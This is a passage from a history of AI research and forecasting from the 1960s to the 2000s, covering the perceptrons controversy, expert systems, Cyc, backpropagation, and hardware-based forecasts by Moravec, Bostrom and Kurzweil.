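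These proofs cover perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert had only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called testing it an important research problem. The judgement proved wrong in the 1980s, when researchers trained such networks by backpropagation.

David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people are also bad at the tasks in the proofs. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. His reply was a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of perception but a weaker one of it as a route to general intelligence, because a person can still count the dots, and Minsky and Papert pointed out that simple programs on ordinary computers could handle all the patterns they discussed.

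### How the dispute over perceptrons ended

Connectionism was already in decline by 1969, when Minsky and Papert published their proofs of the perceptron's limits in *Perceptrons*. The Stanford Research Institute's neural network project had run out of money in 1966, and its researchers moved to symbolic AI and built the robot Shakey. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to engineering uses such as antennas. Widrow told Olazaran that the proofs were "pretty much irrelevant" because his group had been working on more complicated networks, but by the time they appeared he had left the field and did not consider it practical to return. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

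Money and rivalry also played a part. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers had been trying to get money for bigger machines although their work didn't seem to be going anywhere, and that he and Papert began working out the theory at that point. Papert later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research and that they wanted to stop funding and effort from being wasted on connectionist methods. Minsky and Rosenblatt had been at school together and argued in public at conferences. Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute thought Minsky resented an upstart's fame in a field where Minsky had had little success. Papert's admission is stronger evidence, because Rosen was a competitor guessing at Minsky's motives.

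The two sides also had different sponsors. The Navy funded Rosenblatt, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) generously funded the symbolic laboratories at MIT and Stanford. Haigh repeats a report that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. The separation became formal in 1971, when, according to Newell, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence decided to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition, the main subject of neural network research.

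In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the official history, in which researchers had to abandon neural networks, was a product of symbolic AI's rise as an institution. His interviews show that projects closed in 1966, so the proofs published in 1969 cannot be the reason. But he assumes that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific dispute ends, because what counts as superior is settled only through the dispute. His conclusion therefore follows partly from his method. The projects had a real technical problem, since nobody could train networks with several layers, and the field recovered after researchers solved it.

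### What researchers expected in the 1970s

A survey Michie published in 1973 gives the best picture of opinion at the time. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence were asked in 1972 when computers would show intelligence at adult human level.

| Answer | Calendar years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | By 1992 | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
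| In more than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022, well after the dates forecast by Simon, 1980, and Good, 1978. Respondents apparently did not say how confident they were. Muehlhauser knows of no earlier survey of this kind, so nobody can measure how far opinion had moved. Part of the apparent change may come from the survey including a wider group than a few outspoken optimists.

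Accounts of the period often cite a much earlier date, from a November 1970 *Life* article in which Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Others in the field told Darrach that this was optimistic, and many suggested 15 years. Minsky denied the quotation at once, wrote a long rebuttal and later said the quotation was made up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey and had spent much time with Darrach, said that many direct quotes were imaginary or out of context. According to Raphael, Darrach described watching Shakey hurry between offices, although the team was changing computers during his visit and never gave him a demonstration. The article also misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Rosen, however, told Olazaran that the article contained some good material as well as rubbish.

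Minsky may still have said something similar, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. But the quotation comes from an unreliable reporter, so Minsky's own published estimate of 1967, "within a generation", is better evidence of what he thought.

The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that John McCarthy, who helped organise the Dartmouth project, founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years". He explained that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs, and described the requirement as "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In this report's terms, the Einsteins represent insight and the Manhattan Project represents accumulation, which cannot begin until somebody knows what to build.

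A missing idea greatly widens the range of a forecast, as a hypothetical example shows. If general AI needs a thousand times more of some input that doubles every 18 to 30 months, it needs about ten doublings, which take 15 to 25 years. Suppose instead that it needs one new idea, with a median wait of 50 years and the same chance of discovery every year. There is then a 5% chance that the idea is found within four years and a 5% chance that it is still missing after 216. Real forecasters don't know the yearly chance or the number of missing ideas, so their range should be wider still. The latest date in Good's 1959 guess was 2.25 times as far off as the earliest, compared with 100 times in McCarthy's. McCarthy still thought AI might arrive within a few years, but he no longer ruled out a wait of centuries.

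### Whether there was a first AI winter

Many accounts describe the 1970s as the first "AI winter", a period of lost confidence and funding. The Open University gives the usual version, in which *Perceptrons* helped end funding for neural networks, the US government made massive cuts to almost every kind of AI, and research slowed greatly.

Two historians dispute the usual account of an AI winter in the 1970s. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He accepted that the Lighthill report and a requirement that the Pentagon fund mission-oriented research caused difficulties, but thought that the promise of applications had kept overall funding up. Haigh cites membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, which grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years of the winter. The association as a whole grew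 by less than half from 1969 to 1978. Haigh suggests that cuts hit a few elite laboratories hardest, and that people from those laboratories wrote the memoirs on which later histories relied.

Membership figures measure interest, so they do not show how much funding AI lost, but they are evidence against a general collapse. They also show that a field can grow while its members' forecasts lengthen. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, remembered "explosive growth" when he arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

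### From general to specialised programs

Researchers responded to these difficulties by changing what they built. Newell describes a period from about 1965 to 1975 when many gave up on impressive single feats and studied common sense through small puzzles, such as having a program work out how a monkey could reach some bananas. By 1975 attention had moved to large practical tasks and to programs filled with specialist knowledge, later called expert systems.

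Specialist knowledge limits search, so a program that knows enough about a subject to discard nearly all the options at each step can find long solutions that a general method would never reach. But knowledge that rules out options in chemistry is no help in medicine, so each new subject needs its own. Some researchers announced in 1977 that knowledge had replaced search as the field's paradigm. Newell doubted this, because the new programs still had to search unless their problems were very easy for the amount of knowledge they contained. He thought the field had broadened, and that intelligent programs needed to search both for a solution and through their own memory for relevant knowledge.

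According to Nilsson, researchers moved to specialised programs because general intelligent systems had proved very hard to build. They could also build and test a specialised program within a few years, without a theory of general intelligence. Few of these researchers kept publishing dates for human-level AI. The collection Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolated from computer power rather than from progress in programs.

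## Expert systems and the return of neural networks, 1980 to 1995

Expert systems, the specialised programs of the 1970s, became a business in the 1980s. Companies and governments spent heavily on them, but very few people based forecasts of general AI on them. Meanwhile, researchers, mostly outside the leading AI laboratories, were learning to train neural networks with more than one layer.

### How an expert system reasons

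An expert system contains if-then rules, a working memory that holds the facts of the current case, and an inference engine that finds the rules whose conditions those facts meet. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1 for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, to check orders for its VAX computers. A typical system had about 90 components, as McDermott writes in *The Formative Years*, and R1 had to add missing parts and draw diagrams of how everything fitted together. These three invented rules are much simpler than R1's but work in the same way:

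1. If the order has a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.
3. If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free one, put the controller there.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive without a controller, and the other parts fill the only cabinet. At first only rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller to working memory. Rule 2 then applies and the engine adds a cabinet, which lets rule 3 place the controller. The engine infers that the order needs another cabinet by forward chaining, which means working from known facts to new ones, even though nobody wrote a rule for this order.

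R1's rules were detailed. One rule, translated into rough English in a University of Auckland text, starts by checking that the program has reached the stage of mounting parts in containers and that the computer is not one of five VAX models. McDermott (1980) explains in *R1* that, with enough such detail, the program could build a single acceptable configuration without generating and testing alternatives. It therefore largely avoided the combinatorial explosion, but only for VAX computers.

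Digital had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The company used R1 regularly from January 1980. By 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, but keeping it working required expensive rewriting. Middlesex University puts the annual saving at $25 million, while a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig puts it at $40 million.

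### Commercial and national targets

According to Russell and Norvig, whom Muehlhauser quotes, other companies quickly followed. By 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). The Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which included work on autonomous vehicles. Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. In both the Japanese project and MCC, AI was one part of a programme that also covered chip design and human-computer interfaces, so Japan's ten-year plan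 was not clearly a forecast of general AI by 1991.

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about useful, narrow programs, though he calls the evidence mixed. Daniel Crevier, who later wrote a history of AI, remembered that in the early 1980s broad AI still seemed many years away, while programs that captured an expert's decisions seemed close. In a 1984 *Fortune* article, Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank said that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. They thought significant advances would need breakthroughs in programming, so sales of expert systems gave them little basis for predicting when general AI would arrive. The few dated forecasts from these years, by Moravec and David Waltz, relied on computer power.

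Some evidence counts against Muehlhauser's reading. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by asking whether AI researchers were close to a breakthrough and compared genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser dismisses this as a hook, because the rest of the article describes how hard it was to make even narrow programs work. Schank's anecdote in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is harder to dismiss. A property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies told Schank that such programs already contained everything a person knew and behaved just like that person. At least one investor was therefore confused about what he was backing, but he thought general AI already existed, so he was not forecasting its arrival.

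### The 1984 warning and the contraction

Schank told this story on a panel at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case for the next five years, in which DARPA's vehicles and the Fifth Generation project failed, every start-up collapsed and nobody could get money for AI. Some researchers already called this an "AI winter". McDermott did not think the worst case was likely, but he wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public.

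Schank worried that large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had hardly studied the subject, and that disappointed executives would complain to the Defense Department. He also admitted that ten years earlier he had expected to solve certain problems within a decade, and he now thought fifty years might not be enough. John McDermott, who wrote R1, was less worried because he expected disappointed customers to become better informed rather than give up on AI. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shake-out among companies but thought government funding would continue and probably grow.

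According to *AI winter*, an archived online history, the market for Lisp machines, computers built to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987. In 1988 the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI, contrary to Ohlander's expectation. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low in about 1999, according to *Between the Booms*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*.

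Drew McDermott's five-year timeline was about right, but the contraction was milder than his worst case. The column's author found no sign that universities had dropped AI courses, and companies kept using rule-based programs under names such as "business logic". The panel had been discussing money and reputation, and a slump in expert system sales was weak evidence about when general AI would arrive.

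### Cyc and the million axioms

Douglas Lenat started Cyc at MCC in 1984 to move beyond expert systems to something broader by giving computers the common sense those systems lacked. McCarthy had illustrated this lack with MYCIN, a medical program. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else, although the patient would die long before the treatment ended.

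In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed encoding the contents of an encyclopedia together with everything its writers assumed readers already knew. One of their examples, from McCarthy, is "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington was alive and had heard the news. To make the same inference, a program must contain the knowledge that people react only to events they are aware of, and that news about famous people reaches their rivals.

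They expected this knowledge to make learning easier, because a program that knows a lot can treat a new fact as a variation on an old one. If Cyc had a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy, and already linked warfare with medicine, it could propose a similar rule for fighting bacteria, which a person would only have to check. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum predicted that a program's intelligence would change qualitatively once its knowledge crossed certain thresholds.

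Lenat and his colleagues estimated the labour from the size of a one-volume encyclopedia, which has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. They assumed that a person could enter one paragraph a day:

30,000 paragraphs ÷ 200 working days a year ≈ 150 person-years

They gave themselves roughly a decade. The estimate assumed that articles would need fewer new common-sense entries as the work went on. In 1985 each article required dozens, but they guessed that after the first few thousand articles the rate would settle at about 0.1 per article. At that rate, the last 27,000 articles would need only 2,700 new entries, compared with about 650,000 at two dozen per article.

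For most stages of the work, they stated how they would measure progress and what they would do if the stage failed, which makes their plan much easier to check than Simon's or Minsky's forecasts. But they had no evidence of how much knowledge a program needs before it can learn by reading, because nobody had built a program that could.

Ten years later, Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had used about 100 person-years and entered about a million axioms by hand. He recalled that the plan had been to enter a million, then have the program gather more through reading and machine learning from the mid-1990s, and that he had known from the start that there was little chance of success. But in 1995 he wrote only that Cyc was "moving toward" the point where it could support such learning, and that his hopes for the next ten years were very high.

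Lenat also warned against judging Cyc by its number of axioms. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. One general rule that people in one occupation usually do not belong to another, plus a thousand rules such as "surgeons are doctors", made about a million separate rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons" unnecessary. The number of axioms was easy to extrapolate, but it was a better measure of the builders' output than of Cyc's knowledge.

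In 2016 Cyc's developers declared it ready for work, as MIT Technology Review reported in *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*. The project eventually produced about 30 million assertions and took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, according to Yuxi Liu's history of it, which Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*. *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary on the mailing list PlanetKR, gives similar figures. Liu concludes that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Cyc had some thirty times as many assertions as in 1995 but had not started to learn as Lenat had hoped. A still larger collection might have worked, but Lenat's forecast did not specify how many assertions to try before stopping.

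### Training a hidden layer

Connectionists had long known that extra layers would remove the perceptron's limits. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an article in *Nature* that drew wide attention to a way of training them, called backpropagation. It uses units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so that a small change to any weight slightly changes the final answer. For a network with one hidden layer, which lies between the inputs and the output, each round of training has four steps:

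1. Run an example through the network and record every unit's output.
2. Subtract the correct answer from the network's answer to get the error.
3. Calculate each hidden unit's share of the error. This is the error times the weight from that unit to the output, times the slope of the unit's response. For the usual S-shaped unit, the slope is its output × (1 − its output).
4. Change each weight by −rate × (error share of the receiving unit) × (signal through the connection).

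A single layer of weights cannot compute exclusive-or, which should give 0 for inputs 1 and 1. If hidden units A and B produce 0.8 and 0.6 for those inputs, their weights to the output unit are 1 and −0.5, and the output unit adds what it receives, the result is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the error is 0.5. A's share of the error is 0.5 × 1 × 0.16 = 0.08, and B's is 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.24 = −0.06.

With a rate of 0.5, the output weights become 0.8 and −0.65. The weights from the inputs to A fall by 0.04, and those to B rise by 0.03. On the same example the network now gives about 0.23, which is closer to 0. B responds more strongly when both inputs are on, and it also reduces the output more. After many rounds with all four examples, the network can reach a solution like this:

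| Inputs | A: at least one input is 1 | B: both inputs are 1 | Output: A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody has to specify what A or B detects. But unlike the perceptron rule, backpropagation isn't guaranteed to find a solution when one exists, because training can stop at weights that no small change improves.

The method also needed a lot of data and computing power. Its first high-profile success came at Bell Labs, where researchers began work on reading handwritten postcodes in the mid-1980s. In 1996 the company NCR put their technology into cheque-reading machines. Rumelhart and his co-authors gave no date for human-level AI in their article, and said the procedure in its current form was not a plausible model of how brains learn. A forecaster could extrapolate growth in data and computing power, but no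 result yet linked any amount of them to general intelligence.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of theory of the mind, however well they learned. They pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property they called systematicity. A symbolic theory explains this easily, because both thoughts contain the same symbols in different positions and follow the same rules. But a network could have a unit for the first thought and none for the second. If it instead switched on separate units for "John", "loves" and "girl", it could not distinguish the two thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone might build a network that handled structure properly, but thought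 it would just be running a symbolic system on different hardware.

Paul Smolensky replied with a method for representing structure in a network. He gave each word and each role a list of numbers and multiplied them together. Let John be (1, 0) and the girl (0, 1), and let the lover's role be (1, 0) and the loved one's (0, 1). Multiplying every number for a word by every number for its role, and adding the results for the two people, gives a grid:

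- John loves the girl: 1 0 / 0 1
- The girl loves John: 0 1 / 1 0

Simply adding the two words would give (1, 1) in both cases. In 1990 David Chalmers trained a network to turn encoded active sentences into passive ones without first extracting the words. It worked on some sentences it had not been trained on, which is evidence that a network can use structure without copying a symbolic program step by step.

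Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered Smolensky that same year. They accepted that a network could be systematic, but wanted a theory in which it had to be systematic, since people always are. That is a fair demand of a theory of the human mind but a weaker objection to using neural networks to build AI, because an engineer needs only one network that works.

If Fodor and Pylyshyn were right, improving ordinary networks would never be enough, and researchers still had to discover the mind's symbols and rules. They did not say when that would happen. Fodor was not optimistic, and had argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that cognitive science had made almost no progress on general reasoning. Smolensky and Chalmers, who replied to the argument about what networks could represent, gave no timetable either.

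### Brooks's robots

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected both symbolic AI and connectionism. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he complained that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more" and that researchers had retreated into specialised subproblems. The remark supports Muehlhauser's view of the decade, though Brooks was promoting a rival research programme.

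The older robot Shakey built a model of its surroundings, planned a route through the model and tried to follow it. Brooks instead built robots from layers that each connected sensors to movement. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. All the layers ran at once, and higher layers could override parts of lower ones. No part of the robot held a complete map or plan. Brooks denied that this was connectionism, because he designed the connections by hand and did not look for representations spread across many identical units.

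Brooks used the history of evolution to estimate how much work remained. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but humans in roughly their present form appeared only 2.5 million years ago. He concluded that language and expert reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and react to its surroundings, so researchers should start with insects. Cyc took the opposite approach, starting with facts and leaving out perception. But the time evolution took may be a poor guide to how hard something is to engineer, because evolution was not directed at producing reasoning. Turing had also pointed out that an experimenter can look for the cause of a weakness and fix it.

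Brooks did not use those billions of years to forecast a date. He wrote that only experiments with real robots could settle the doubts about his approach. By the early 2000s iRobot, a company he founded with his students, had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners.

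## Forecasts from computer power, 1976 to 2005

The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes three from 1971 to 1992. Hans Moravec made two of them, and David Waltz, a computer scientist at Brandeis University and the computer company Thinking Machines, made the third. Both men estimated how much computing the brain does and extended the trend in computer hardware until it reached that level. Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that the collection lacks, so there may be others from these years.

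Muehlhauser thinks few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility partly because they remembered the failed forecasts of the 1960s. They also had little to extrapolate. McCarthy was waiting for conceptual breakthroughs, and the number of rules in an expert system did not measure general intelligence. But the price of computing had fallen steadily for decades. Anyone willing to estimate the brain's computing power in operations per second could extrapolate that trend to forecast when a computer that powerful would be affordable.

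Few AI researchers wanted to base forecasts on computer power. Moravec (1977), in *INTELLIGENT MACHINES*, complained that the field had played down its shortage of computing power, partly because researchers feared that admitting it would make AI look impractical and reduce its funding.

### Moravec's first calculation

Moravec was a student of McCarthy's at Stanford, working on computer vision. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories:

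1. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends as an image of a million points, renewed ten times a second.
2. The visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as finding edges. It therefore performs about 10,000 such operations on a full image every second.
3. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one operation on one image, so it was 1.6 million times too slow.

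He reduced this to 100,000 because a program does not have to apply every operation to every part of the picture. He assumed that the whole brain had 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, and concluded that it was about a million times as powerful as a PDP-10.

In 1976 the parts for a machine nearly as powerful as a PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so the parts for a million of them would have cost $1 billion. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected mass production of microprocessors to cut it a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, which would put "human equivalence within reach" for $1 million by 1986. At the earlier rate, a thousandfold fall would have taken until 1991.

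### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the best-known version of the calculation. It measures computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
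3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

This is the computing power needed for a program that does the same job as brain tissue. Simulating the tissue itself would take more, because the estimate allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, and Moravec thought that probably wasn't enough to simulate one.

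The third step is the weakest. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that in the 1980s Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In the published commentary on the 1998 paper, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly specialised, and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10^16. Moravec replied that counting signals measures activity rather than useful results. Neither could settle the matter because nobody had a program known to do the same job as a comparable piece of the cortex.

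Moravec thought Deep Blue's chess match against Kasparov supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match that rate, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the match is weak evidence for his estimate.

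To get a date, he assumed that human-like machines would make economic sense once their computers cost about $1,000. The calculation then has this form:

hardware date = starting year + doubling time × log2(power needed ÷ power available)

In the commentary, Moravec gave a simplified example in which an ordinary computer starts with 100 MIPS and needs a million times more to match the brain, which is about 20 doublings. Starting from 1998, it would get there in 2018 if power doubled every year and in 2028 if it doubled every 18 months. Moravec thought the doubling time had shrunk from 18 months in the 1980s to 12 in the late 1990s, and he expected home computers to match the brain before 2030.

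Changing the brain estimate does not move the date much. A tenfold increase adds 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months each, so even Sandberg's figure would delay the date by only ten years. The price of the machine matters more. In 1974 Moravec imagined an Apollo-scale project that would spend a few billion dollars and reach human-level power in about ten years. Replacing that project's machine with a $1,000 computer adds about 21 doublings, or more than 30 years, while raising the brain estimate from 10^12 in 1974 to 10^14 in 1998 added fewer than seven doublings.

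### How others changed the inputs

Waltz (1988), in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, estimated that the most powerful computers of the time had at most a four-millionth of the brain's power. The price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years, and he expected parallel processors to become cheaper at the same rate. At that rate, a four-million-fold gap would close in 33 years, so in 2021 a machine with the brain's power would cost as much as the largest computers of 1988.

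In *The coming technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence, rather than just human-level intelligence, within thirty years. He based this largely on the hardware trend. Three of the four routes he described (intelligent computers, large networks and close links between people and computers) depended mainly on better hardware, and the fourth was biological improvement of the human mind. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

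In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 as his low estimate. For his high estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives about 10^17. He also based his hardware date on the best supercomputer rather than a cheap computer, which made the date earlier. Ray Kurzweil still used a $1,000 computer in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but he assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second for each connection, which gives a total of 2 × 10^16. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used 10^16.

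| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Hardware date | Date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | About 10^12 (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million | 1986 | Perhaps soon after |
| Waltz, 1988 | 4 million times the best computers | As costly as the largest of 1988 | About 2021, from his figures | Perhaps "within our lifetimes" |
| Vinge, 1993 | No figure of his own | Not specified | Not specified | 2005 to 2030, superhuman |
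| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | Before 2030 | About 2020 to 2048 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | Best supercomputer | 2004–2008 to 2015–2024 | By about 2033, superhuman |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | About 2020 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | About 2020 | 2029 |

Moravec's entry in the last column covers almost three decades because he told a commentator he was working towards AI "around 2020" but wrote in the paper that computers would master the hardest human skills within another half century.

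### The wait for software

To predict AI's arrival from computer power, forecasters must estimate when hardware will be powerful enough, then add the time needed to write or train the software. These forecasters usually assumed that the added time would be short, often without defending the assumption. Moravec stated it outright in a draft book chapter, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, writing that the growth of computing power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines. Bostrom and Kurzweil defended it by arguing that neuroscience would reveal enough about the brain for engineers to copy its methods.

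Waltz thought hardware would probably be the easiest part of building general AI, and that researchers also needed a science of cognition, which they did not have. His hardware date is therefore closer to an earliest date for general AI than to an expected one.

A forecast that general AI will arrive soon is hard to justify if people have to hand-code the intelligence. Cyc's builders had estimated 150 person-years of work, and a computer a thousand times as fast would not have let them write axioms a thousand times as fast. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, but Wlodzislaw Duch pointed out in the 1998 commentary that little came of the project.

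Learning makes the assumption more plausible, because a faster computer can use the same short training program to train a bigger network on more examples. Waltz thought an intelligent system would have to learn much of its structure, because hand coding would be too slow and unreliable, and adding programmers does not speed up a large project. But he thought it very unlikely that learning alone could organise a whole mind.

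Danny Hillis, who designed Thinking Machines' Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 small processors, went further in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior* (1988), arguing that people can build something they do not fully understand. His example was a fluid simulation in which billions of identical particles move at one speed on a hexagonal grid and bounce off one another. It produces realistic turbulence, although nobody can solve the equations for most flows. He had also evolved programs that sorted numbers very efficiently, but could not explain how they worked. He hoped that intelligence might emerge in a similar way, but admitted that this was "just a dream". A Science Musings column (1988) attributed the hope to the most optimistic AI researchers.

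Copying the brain also fits the assumption, because it replaces the missing theory with measurements and computation. But researchers need to know what to measure. An article in Skeptic magazine objected that nobody had a realistic computer model of a single synapse or neuron, which faster hardware alone does not provide.

Moravec belonged to neither group. In his replies to commentators, he preferred specialised learning methods to neural networks for robots. He expected researchers to find the software through trial and error, and took evolution as evidence that a path of small, useful steps exists.

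### Missing ideas and cheap experiments

McCarthy replied to his student Moravec within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that existing ideas were sure to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He thought existing computers could do it with the right program.

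McCarthy also used Moravec's own numbers against him. If human vision applies 1,000 operations to each image and a PDP-10 takes 160 seconds per operation, the computer needs 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture fully. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If researchers knew a brute-force solution to vision, as Moravec claimed, he could have demonstrated it on one picture. The objection is strong because a slow computer can still run a correct program.

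Moravec had already partly answered this in his case for hardware, arguing that researchers find the right program by testing wrong ones. At 44 hours a picture, they can process about 200 pictures a year, while a computer a thousand times as fast could process 200,000. He compared this to flight, where powerful engines got clumsy aeroplanes into the air and engineers then refined the wings. McCarthy partly agreed, and wrote that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

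In 1998 Moravec added a historical argument that progress in AI depended on computer power. The computers available to most AI projects had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because falling prices led to more researchers having computers rather than to each having a more powerful one. After 1990, power doubled yearly, and programs began to recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country. Chess programs had run on the best computers throughout and had kept improving.

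The economist Robin Hanson answered in the commentary that these were the fields where everyone expected speed to matter. Many researchers had chosen other problems because they thought the obstacle was their programs' lack of knowledge. Hanson also asked whether, by Moravec's logic, a funder should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with an example in which 1,000 researchers have adequate hardware in year 20, while ten researchers sharing the same computer budget have it in year 14. But he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time. He thus conceded that the date of AI depends on how many experiments the software takes as well as on adequate hardware. Hanson pointed out that the model needed this number, which nobody knew.

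For neural networks, at least, the shortage of computing power was real. Hillis told Web of Stories that the Connection Machine allowed perhaps 10,000 times as many artificial neurons as before, and that this was still a thousand to a million times too few. A speaker in an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2024) remembered the machine recognising a hammer and pliers in demonstrations, which the speaker called pretty crude. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers by then, so in this case the method existed before the hardware it needed.

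Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* considers a world in which computers powerful enough to run a human-level mind are already cheap when somebody finds the missing idea. AI could then spread very quickly, but forecasters could not have predicted the timing from the hardware trend.

### Hardware and ability compared with events

Moravec's 1976 hardware forecast was far too high. He predicted that $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s by the mid-1980s. By his own later account, $10,000 bought a workstation of about 1 MIPS at that time, so $1 million bought the equivalent of about 100 PDP-10s. The comparison is slightly unfair because he had priced bare processors and memory, not complete workstations.

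Later hardware forecasts were more accurate. IBM's Blue Gene passed 10^14 operations a second in 2005 and the Summit supercomputer passed 10^17 in 2018, both within Bostrom's ranges. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which sold for $1,599 in 2022 (about $900 in 1998 prices), performs about 8 × 10^13 arithmetic operations a second at ordinary precision and more than 10^14 at the lower precision that neural networks can use. Moravec's date for processing speed was therefore about right, although a graphics card is less flexible than the general-purpose computer he had in mind. At ordinary precision, the card is about 240 times slower than Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2020.

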